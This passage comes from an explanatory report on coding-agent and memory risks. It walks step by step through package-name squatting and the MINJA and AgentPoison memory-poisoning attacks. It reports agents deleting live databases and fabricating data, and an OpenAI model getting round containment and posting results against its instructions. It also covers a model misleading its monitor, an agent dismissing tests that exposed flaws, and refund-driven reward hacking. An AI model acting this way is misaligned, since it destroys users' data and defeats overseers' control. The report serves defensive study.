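|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
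| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

The reminder helped three of the models a lot, with almost no downside, so these models can evidently avoid many flaws that they leave in by default. But most of the code failed even with the reminder.

Ordinary testing can miss security flaws. Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature for importing data from uploaded files. It compiled the code, wrote its own tests and fixed a bug they revealed. The result passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because Kimi K3 had used a standard file reader that lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of object the program creates. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the same reader.

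The agents did best on memory errors, where the protection is usually a check right beside the risky line. They produced working, secure code in about 34% of those attempts, but in fewer than 1% of attempts where the program had to withhold private information. The agents were not told which information was private, so they had to think about who might misuse the program.

These scores are bad, and they show that the fact that a program works is very weak evidence that it is secure. They do not show that models write worse code than people, because Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult cases, and the vulnerabilities came from real software whose original developers had mostly made the same mistakes. Some of the models even reproduced the flawed original from memory.

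### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers usually install packages of ready-made software from public libraries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models were invented. The samples included 205,474 different invented names.

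An invented name normally causes only an error message when someone tries to install it. It becomes a security hole if an attacker gets there first:

1. The attacker asks popular models a lot of programming questions and collects the package names they invent.
2. The attacker uploads malicious software under one of those names. Anyone with an email address can do this, and neither library reviews first-time uploads.
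3. The boat company's developer asks a model for code that prints tickets. The model's answer includes a command to install the invented package.
4. The developer runs the command, or an agent does. The package now exists, so it installs normally, and the attacker's code can run on the developer's computer.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study with five newer models and found that 3.6–5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The best commercial model in the earlier study already had a rate of 3.6%. All five models produced the same 104 invented names, so a malicious package published under one of them could reach customers of several AI companies.

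Attackers don't seem to be exploiting invented package names on a large scale yet. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared in the public libraries within about six months, and only one of those is known to have contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or to people protecting the name. However, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had been used for malware. Churilov tested models that could not look anything up, and an agent that checks the library first may make fewer mistakes. But checking that a package exists doesn't help once an attacker has created it, so a business also needs to check who published it.

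### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the programming company Replit. SFist (2025) reported that he had declared a freeze on changes and that the agent's instructions included a rule to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". But these were only text instructions, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. SaaStr later explained that Lemkin's team had not realised that the test version of the application used the same database.

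The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that after some database queries came back empty, Replit's agent ran commands that deleted the live data, including 1,206 records of executives and 1,196 company profiles. The agent then told the user, Lemkin, that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

The agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Lemkin accused it of lying. Neither explanation is reliable, because a model's account of its own mistake is more generated text, and SaaStr acknowledged that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about restoring data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described the restore feature, so Lemkin could have checked. The agent did fabricate other things, including a database of 4,000 fictional people. Lemkin says he repeated an instruction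 to it eleven times in capital letters, but the sources disagree about whether he was telling it to stop inventing data or to stop changing code.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. According to Fortune (2025), the company began automatically separating test and live databases, improved its restore feature and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's documentation now says that a published application gets a separate database from the one used during development. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

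In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that handles bookings for car rental businesses. The founder said in a report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026) that the deletion took one command and nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent reached the live system from a test system by using an access token with far too broad permissions. The hosting company, Railway, did not require confirmation for the deletion and kept the backups on the same storage volume as the data. Railway later helped to resolve the problem.

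### Safeguards for an ordinary coding job

Suppose the boat company's booking system sometimes records the same booking twice. The owner wants an agent to fix the code and remove the duplicates. The usual safeguards would work like this:

- **Least privilege.** The owner gives the agent only the access the job requires. It can edit the booking code but can't reach the payment system or the company's email, and its access expires when the job ends.
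- **Separate test and live systems.** The agent works on a copy of the system filled with made-up bookings. If it deletes them all, nobody misses a boat.
- **Reversible actions.** Version control, which keeps every earlier version of the code, lets the owner undo a bad edit. The clean-up marks duplicates as cancelled instead of deleting them, and the company keeps a backup that the agent's password can't reach.
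- **Approval for risky steps.** Before the change goes live, someone reviews the code and a list of the bookings it will cancel. If the agent wants a new package, that person checks where it comes from.

Separate databases would probably have prevented the Replit deletion, whatever the agent did. PocketOS had a separate test system, but the agent's access token undermined that separation. Safeguards also need to cover mistakes in the instructions. If two people with the same name have booked the same trip, the agent may correctly follow a rule that cancels one of the bookings, and nobody will notice unless they look at the list.

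### Why asking for permission often fails

Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

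Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and people may be more careful at work than these testers, who had no project of their own to lose. Even so, the decline over a session is strong evidence against relying on repeated permission requests.

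A sandbox is the better solution for most commands, because it restricts the five-hundredth command as firmly as the first. If the boat company's agent can reach only the test database, it can run commands without asking, and the owner needs to pay attention only when a change leaves the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new ability, and that any job that needs the network or the host computer weakens the isolation. A sufficiently capable model may also find a flaw in the sandbox, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

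Auto mode is a compromise for jobs unsuited to a sandbox. The filter that checks commands receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a bad explanation can't affect its decision. This precaution is sensible because Mythos 5's claims about a simulation misled a monitor that read the model's reasoning. But in an early test, the filter missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

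### Help for attackers and AI developers

OpenAI's reassuring judgement about malware applied only to the Codex of 2021. By 2026, models were breaking into real companies' systems during tests. Chen and colleagues had expected better models to need more study, and suggested monitoring for abuse and limiting how fast customers could send requests. Neither measure works once a company has published a model's weights, and Chen and colleagues warned that both might become less effective as models improved.

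Faster AI development is a risk even when the code does exactly what its users want. A secure, well-tested program that trains a more dangerous model would pass every check on the boat company's list. Whether coding ability leads to rapid self-improvement depends on how much of AI research a model can do.

### The case for letting models program

A developer who wanted to follow Tegmark's rule would probably have to filter code out of the training data, and the model would lose a very useful skill. Avoiding specialised training would not be enough. Early tests showed that GPT-3 could write simple programs even though OpenAI had not specifically trained it to, because the web text it learned from included some code.

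A model that can find a way out of a sandbox can also help its developers find and close the hole. In Wu and colleagues' test of six models, the best one wrote working, secure code for 25.1% of the tasks, while at least one model succeeded on 44.0%. They conclude that a second model could catch some of the first one's mistakes, although they didn't test this. No model succeeded on the other 56%, so AI review would still miss a lot.

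Code is also easier to check than most things a model does. A person can read it before it runs, test it on harmless data and undo a change afterwards. But people have to do these checks, because the model can't always do them on their behalf. Kimi K3 sometimes treated its own tests as too strict when they revealed a security problem. A more worrying possibility, which Chen and colleagues raised in 2021, is that a highly capable model trained to win people's approval might write code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful. A test would catch such code only if somebody had thought to test for that particular harm.

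## What changes when a model prompts itself, keeps a memory and works with other models?

Most checks on code apply to one program or command at a time. They are less useful when an agent makes thousands of decisions by itself, saves notes that affect its later jobs, or hands part of the work to other agents. Madhav's 2023 notes on the Tegmark interview include complaints about all three, with AutoGPT and its makeshift memory as the examples.

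### How AutoGPT worked

The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, which ran on GPT-4, in March 2023. *Decoding Auto-GPT* follows it through a request for a vegan chocolate recipe:

1. **Goal.** The user asks for the recipe. GPT-4 turns the request into a role, "RecipeGPT", and five smaller goals.
2. **Prompt.** The scaffold combines the role, the goals, a list of permitted commands and a summary of the work so far. In the first round the summary says only that the agent has been created.
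3. **Plan and action.** GPT-4 writes down its thoughts, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, such as a web search for popular recipes.
4. **Result.** The scaffold runs the search and saves the text it finds.
5. **New prompt.** The scaffold stores the whole exchange in a database. GPT-4 summarises the stored steps, the scaffold puts the summary into the next prompt, and the loop starts again.

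If a web page claims that honey is vegan and GPT-4 copies this into its summary, AutoGPT's next round starts from the mistake. The criticism step may not catch it, because the same model writes the criticism from the same summary. AutoGPT often got stuck repeating a step it had already done, so it was not very useful or dangerous.

### Finding an old note

*LLM Powered Autonomous Agents* (Weng, 2023) divides an agent's memory into two parts. Short-term memory is the text in the model's context, and long-term memory is usually an outside store that the agent can search.

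In a search by meaning, a separate model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose RecipeGPT searches for how to sweeten the chocolate, and its question has the vector (3, 4).

| Stored note | Vector | Similarity to the question |
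|---|---|---|
| Maple syrup works well in vegan chocolate | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| Melt the cocoa butter slowly | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| The second draft is in the recipes folder | (4, −3) | 0 |

The usual measure is cosine similarity. The scaffold multiplies each pair of matching numbers, adds the results and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For the maple syrup note, this gives (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25, or 0.96. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The scaffold then adds the few highest-scoring notes to the prompt.

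This calculation doesn't depend on whether a note is true or who wrote it. A note with the vector (6, 8) would score a perfect 1 and rank above the maple syrup note, even if an attacker had written it.

### Ten thousand steps

Agents in 2026 use much the same loop but run for far longer, sometimes for days or weeks. A model's context is still limited, so the scaffold regularly replaces older text with a summary. Many agents also keep notes in ordinary files, which they can reread and edit.

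Longer tasks carry more risk even if the model is no worse at any single step. Suppose each step independently has a 0.01% chance of being an action that nobody wanted. The chance of at least one such action in *n* steps is 1 − 0.9999^*n*, which is about 1% for 100 steps, 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. To keep the risk of a 10,000-step task to 1%, a developer would need a rate of about one in a million per step.

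Turchin used the same arithmetic for repeated uses of an AGI, and the assumption that each step is independent is just as doubtful here. The risk may rise during a job, because the model forgets an early instruction or learns from a failed attempt how to make the next one work. Unwanted actions may also come in clusters. If they always came ten at a time, the same average rate would give only about a 10% chance of trouble in 10,000 steps, but the trouble would be worse. Sometimes each step is acceptable by itself and only the sequence does harm, which a rate per step doesn't measure.

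OpenAI ran into several of these difficulties with a model built to work on its own for very long periods, the same model that disproved a famous geometry conjecture in May 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some staff used the model under monitoring, it often kept trying after it hit an obstacle, where earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user. It sometimes got around the restrictions meant to contain it.

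In one job, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post the results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but it followed the contest's rules instead and submitted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later records cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was running on the same contest.

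OpenAI's tests before internal deployment had not revealed this behaviour, so the company paused access and made four changes. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions during long jobs, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that checks the whole run instead of one action at a time, and can pause the work and alert the user.

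OpenAI then replayed a small number of the jobs that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine if it had not timed out. That rating seems fair for a temporary research machine, but it would not be for a server that customers depend on.

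OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It published this account on 20 July and disclosed the next day that models under test had broken into Hugging Face. Better monitoring of internal use had evidently not protected its tests.

### Planted memories

A prompt injection normally stops working when the session ends, but memory can carry it into later sessions. Suppose a company's agent reads an email claiming that the company always sends copies of its invoices to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while one with memory might save the claim as a preference and leak every invoice from then on.

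In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated an early attack of this kind on agents for driving, answering questions and handling medical records. They planted a few records in the agent's memory and searched for a trigger phrase whose vector lay far from those of ordinary questions, so that only questions containing the phrase would retrieve the planted records. With fewer than 0.1% of the records poisoned, the agents retrieved a planted record 82% of the time and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. The attack requires the attacker to have access to the memory and the user's request to contain the trigger.

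Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed both requirements with an attack called MINJA. Their attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory. To make a hospital's agent confuse patient A with patient B, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false claim that A's data is now stored under B.
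2. The agent looks up B instead, and saves the question and its reasoning as an example for future jobs.
3. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter versions of the claim. In the end, the saved question looks ordinary, but the saved reasoning still switches the patients.
4. A doctor asks about A. The memory returns the most similar examples, and the agent copies their reasoning.

Across three kinds of agent, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record worked, and 76.8% of the victims' later questions produced the result the attacker wanted. That second rate was 57% for attacks that switched one patient for another and nearly 99% for a shopping agent running on GPT-4o.

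These agents had fairly empty memories, which can make the attack much more likely to succeed. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the patient attack on GPT-4o-mini. It succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory, but only 6.67% when the memory already held six genuine records, two of them about the patient. They tested only one pair of patients. Dong and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect with patients and almost none with the shopping agent, so genuine memories are an unreliable defence.

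This complicates Turchin's advice to reset an AI's memory between tasks. A reset deletes whatever an attacker has planted, but it also leaves the memory in the state that is easiest to poison. Resetting works best when the agent saves nothing from one task to the next.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna did a series of office, travel, banking or messaging jobs, with a fresh context for each job and one memory for the whole series. The researchers added malicious text to a single tool result in the first job and did not intervene again. They also had another model improve the text by trial and error. The table shows the share of series in which the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later job.

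| Memory system | What it stores | Simple text | Improved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original sessions | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and their relations | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | Several layers, one of them always in the prompt | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | Short extracted facts | 14.5% | 39.8% |

The differences come mostly from what each system does with a text after reading it. Mem0 extracts facts and often dropped the malicious instruction. Graphiti almost always saved the instruction but retrieved it in only a third of the later jobs. Even when a job retrieved the instruction, the agent followed it only about a quarter of the time with the simple text, and less often with Mem0.

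The planted text also spread. When the agent obeyed it, the record of that job could enter the memory too, and the agent could then retrieve both the original and what looked like a precedent in later jobs. Even with the simple text, the agent retrieved a later copy in 18% to 40% of the jobs where it retrieved the instruction, depending on the system. Deleting the original entry may therefore not be enough to remove the instruction.

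Yang and colleagues also made the attack harder by mixing different kinds of work and starting with about 50 ordinary conversations in memory. The attack then never worked on Letta but still affected 45% of the series with Memora. Developers can evidently reduce the risk by choosing a different design, but may lose some usefulness. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that saving and retrieving a lot helps agents with long jobs but also gives attackers more opportunities. It adds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory.

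### Drift without an attacker

An agent can also become less safe by learning from its own experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent fix ordinary software bugs for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the saved strategies in its prompt, although nobody had attacked it or changed the model's weights.

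They then simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that the agent had received a high rating shortly before, after granting an unreasonable refund, and this led it to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. This resembles reward hacking, except that it happened after training and through the memory alone.

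In a third experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memories of past successes pointed towards a bad decision. In one, a medical agent whose soothing advice had earned good feedback told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, harmed the user's or the business's interests in more than 60% of the cases. Without the memories, no model did so in any of them.

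The researchers designed these histories to mislead, so the 60% is a poor guide to how often an ordinary memory would cause trouble. The zero is more important for developers, because an evaluator who tests a model with an empty memory could pass an agent that will behave badly after a few months of work. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, gives the example of a medical assistant that saves a user's remark that caffeine relieves headaches and later relies on it as advice.

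Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules. The average rate of bad decisions in the designed cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, and the coding agent's refusals rose to 66.9%. That is a worthwhile gain for one extra instruction, but the refusal rate was still far below the original 99.4%.

### Private data that stays too long

Isla's assistant might read her passport scan to fill in a booking and save the number in case she needs it again. Months later, a similarity search could retrieve the number during a task that also involves a stranger's web page. Meta's Rule of Two limits what an agent can combine in one session, but a memory can bring private data or hostile text into a session that would otherwise comply with the rule. If several people share the memory, as in the MINJA experiments, one person's details could be retrieved as an example for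 another person's task.

The studies of poisoning and drift did not measure how often agents keep private data too long, so concern about this rests more on reasoning than on evidence. Separate memories for each user and an expiry date for sensitive entries are sensible precautions. The expiry date would have to apply to summaries too, because deleting a passport scan doesn't delete a note that repeats the passport number.

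### OpenClaw and Moltbook

AutoGPT could already pass simple tasks to other models. In early 2026, large numbers of agents with different owners began to interact in public. Many ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the software engineer Peter Steinberger that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps. It can manage a calendar, buy things and reconfigure itself for new tasks. Moltbook is a discussion site for such agents, and people may only watch. The agents visit every few hours and decide whether to post.

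The Center for AI Safety's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* lists some alarming posts. Agents proposed a language that people could not understand, and one agent called for encrypted channels that would keep humans out. In one story, an agent with the goal "save the environment" spammed other agents with advice and locked its owner out of every account until the owner unplugged it.

It is well established that Moltbook existed, had nearly 14,000 communities, and let agents post without approval for each message. The posts are much weaker evidence. Moltbook linked each agent to a human owner, but that link doesn't show whether the owner told the agent what to write. The Center for AI Safety acknowledged that some posts might be pranks or prompted by humans, and described the lockout only as alleged. A reader asked whether there was convincing evidence that it happened.

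Settling such cases would require the agent's instructions and a log of its actions. Test organisations have both, so the messages that Mythos 5 left for other agents in AISI's July test are better evidence. Moltbook does show that many people will connect their agents to strangers' agents with nobody supervising the whole network, which is worrying even if humans wrote all the frightening posts.

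### Why a team may be less careful than one agent

A company's own agents can be unsafe as a team even though they usually share a goal. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams did better on the business goals but worse on ethics and safety.

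*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reason. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of the cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents could not meet both goals. Catching 95% of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 people, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

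In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents that could not message one another, and all nine ran on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two less capable models.

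The gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. The teams tested the finished program less often, so they noticed the missed patients less often. When an agent did notice, it was more likely to explain the problem away or treat it as another agent's job. These differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

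Developers usually want a model to stay within its assigned task, and several of the 2026 incidents happened because a model went beyond it. In a team, though, the same restraint can leave nobody responsible for whether the whole program is safe. The researchers therefore made one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Together, these measures reliably brought the teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. Having agents review each other's work did not, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models.

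The success of the safety lead is good evidence for the diffusion of responsibility explanation, because the role directly changed who was responsible. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

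### Limit the memory or read it?

Turchin and Babcock's group wanted to limit what an AI remembers. The AI safety researcher Seth Herd was more hopeful about agents like AutoGPT. He argued in 2023 that because these agents plan in ordinary language, people may find them easier to oversee than a system whose reasoning is hidden in its weights. On this view, a written memory still poses risks, but people can inspect it.

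Later evidence supports part of his argument. OpenAI's long-running model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was working around a restriction. Shao and colleagues could trace a sudden change in behaviour to one refund because the agent's experience was in readable logs. Finding the cause of a similar change in a model's weights would be far harder.

But readable text is not always honest or easy to judge, as Anthropic found when Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of its monitors. Dong and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could detect MINJA's malicious questions. When they told it exactly which trick to look for, it caught about 97% of the malicious questions in the medical tests but none in the shopping or general-knowledge tests. With a general warning about risk, it caught 53 of 135 in the shopping test, and in one medical test it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless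 questions. In a team, each agent's transcript can look reasonable even when the fault is a check that none of them made.

Herd's argument therefore supports keeping records, but not relying on reading them as the only safeguard. It also conflicts less with the older advice than it first appears to, because a developer can keep a complete log for human reviewers and monitors without letting the agent search it, and can clear the agent's own memory when a job ends. That would suit an agent that looks up sailing times. An agent that works on one problem for three weeks needs its notes, so its developer would have to record where each note came from and retest the agent as the notes build up.

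## How can an AI system modify itself, and what have experiments shown?

Self-modification means any change an AI system makes to its own instructions, scaffold, training or weights. An agent that saves strategies and rereads them, like Shao and colleagues' bug-fixing agent, is already changing how it will behave. Good and Tegmark had in mind the most extreme form, in which AI builds better AI, but researchers have mostly experimented with much smaller changes.

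### Five levels of change

| What the system changes | Example | What people can inspect | How people can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its saved instructions | A coding agent adds "run the tests twice" to the notes it reads before each job. | Every word | Restore the old file and delete any copies in other notes. |
| Its scaffold | The agent rewrites the tool it uses to edit files. | The code, line by line | Go back to the previous version. |
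| The code that trains it | The agent changes the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning. | The code, though its effect on the model appears only after training | Restore the code, discard any model trained with it and train again. |
| Its weights | A model writes its own practice examples and trains on them. | The examples and the model's behaviour in tests, but not what the changed numbers mean | Reload a saved copy of the old weights. |
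| Its successor | An AI system designs and trains a new model with a different structure. | The design, the training data and the test results | Shut down every copy and return to the old model. |

Building a successor raises the same concern, though it isn't strictly self-modification. The levels also overlap. A system that can edit its training code doesn't need separate permission to change its weights, because the next training run will change them.

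The biggest difference among self-modifications is whether people can read the change or it ends up in the model's weights. A programmer can look at a new editing tool and work out what it does. Nobody can work out what a model will do by reading billions of altered weights, so people have to test it instead, and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

Undoing a change to the weights is easy if the developer kept the old file. But restoring that file doesn't reverse what the system did in the meantime. For example, it wouldn't remove the contest entry that OpenAI's long-running model posted on GitHub.

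### One cycle, step by step

A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a practical version that replaces the proof with a test. It works on the scaffold of a coding agent:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains a single simple one. It picks an agent to modify, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
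2. **Find a weakness.** A language model reads the logs of a task the agent failed. Suppose the agent could edit a file only by rewriting all of it, and spoiled a part that had been working.
3. **Rewrite.** The agent edits its own code to add a tool that replaces single lines. The language model it runs on stays the same.
4. **Test.** The system runs the new agent on a set of programming tasks.
5. **Keep or discard.** If the new agent still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive. A mediocre one can stay, because its descendants may turn out better.
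6. **Repeat.** The system picks another parent, which may be the agent it has just made.

The last step distinguishes this from ordinary software testing. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) asks whether a saved change affects how the system produces its next improvement. The new editing tool does, because the agent will use it the next time it edits itself.

The system raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. It also did better than versions without the archive or without self-modification. But the system could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, which people had written.

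### Other experiments, from STOP to Hyperagents

Two years earlier, Zelikman and colleagues had tried a simpler loop in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). They started with a short program, the "improver", which takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions and returns the best one. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored each new improver by how much it improved other programs, assuming that one that did this well would also be good at improving itself.

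*Dalek* (2026) reports that average performance rose from one round to the next with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. A model apparently has to be fairly capable before it can improve its own scaffold. STOP found useful changes less often when the researchers described the scoring rule in English instead of supplying its code.

These systems did not change the model's weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model helps change its own weights. In one experiment, a small model with about a billion weights worked on ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. For each puzzle, the model wrote a "self-edit", a set of instructions for producing practice data and training on it. Ordinary software ran the training. The researchers then rewarded only the self-edits that led to a correct answer, so the model learned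 to write better ones.

On eight new puzzles, 72.5% of the trained model's self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before this practice. The model solved none of the puzzles without changing its weights. The gain is large, but the test was very small. With five self-edits per puzzle, the model succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts, up from eight. The researchers had also picked puzzles that they knew the model could solve with the right training.

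SEAL gives the model much less freedom than the term "self-edit" suggests. In practice, the model chooses training data and a few settings, and people decide how the training works. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the scaffold.

*Hyperagents* (2026) is a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. It puts the agent that does the work and the agent that modifies it into a single program and lets the system edit both, so the system can change how it modifies itself. In one run it got better at grading answers to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. Without being told to, later versions also kept records of their own performance, diagnosed recurring faults and stored lessons for the versions that followed.

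These additions would be expected if a system were getting better at improving itself. But the evidence for them is partly the researchers' reading of the code, which is weaker than a measured increase in the rate of improvement. *Dalek* also cites a comparison in which systems that rewrite their own scaffold did not consistently beat the much simpler method of using the same computing power for more attempts at each problem. The rewritten scaffolds also transferred poorly to new tasks. Some of the gains from self-modification may therefore come from extra computing power and practice on a particular test.

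In some self-improvement experiments, the system gamed its own test or disabled a safeguard, so a rising score doesn't prove that the system has improved. Improvement could be even harder to verify if the system can also change the test. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the agents and their evaluators develop together. This makes sense technically, because a fixed test stops being useful once the agents have mastered it. But people then have no fixed standard for comparing earlier and later versions.

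### When does improvement accelerate?

A system can improve itself for a long time without its rate of improvement increasing. Whether the rate increases depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

Suppose the quality of AI software, *S*, grows as total research effort to the power *r*. If *r* is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as good. If *r* is 0.5, the total effort has to quadruple to make the software twice as good. Now suppose AI does all the research, so the effort added each month is proportional to *S*.

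To double *S*, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. But the software is now twice as good, so the effort arrives twice as fast. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the next three go like this:

| *r* | Time compared with the previous doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
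|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

At *r* = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. No real process can do that, so *r* would have to fall or some resource would have to run short first. At *r* = 1, each doubling takes as long as the last, but software that doubles in quality every year would still change very quickly.

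Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought took 1.2 as their central value for AI software and considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. Over that range, each doubling could take from 0.6 to 2.8 times as long as the last, so progress could either speed up or slow down.

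*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much AI progress raises the productivity of AI research. It measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In the paper's model, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reported gains suggest about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, or 60% of that threshold, though the figure has been rising.

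Their model also shows that even fully automated research will slow down again if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. Good's argument about machines that design better machines leaves out this possibility.

### Could a shortage of computing power slow it down?

The simple model assumes that research needs only AI labour, but researchers also need computers to run their experiments, and better software doesn't build new chips. If half the time on a project goes on thinking and programming and the other half on waiting for experiments, an AI that did the first half instantly would only double the project's speed. Cunningham and colleagues list other possible bottlenecks, including data, human labour and the computing power for training the final model.

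The need for human work can limit progress in a similar way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes making AI cheaper to run, which supplies more automated labour, from enabling it to do more kinds of research, which raises the limit on what that labour can achieve. If people still had to do a tenth of the tasks, and no amount of AI work could make up for a shortage of people, research could go at most ten times as fast as it would with people alone.

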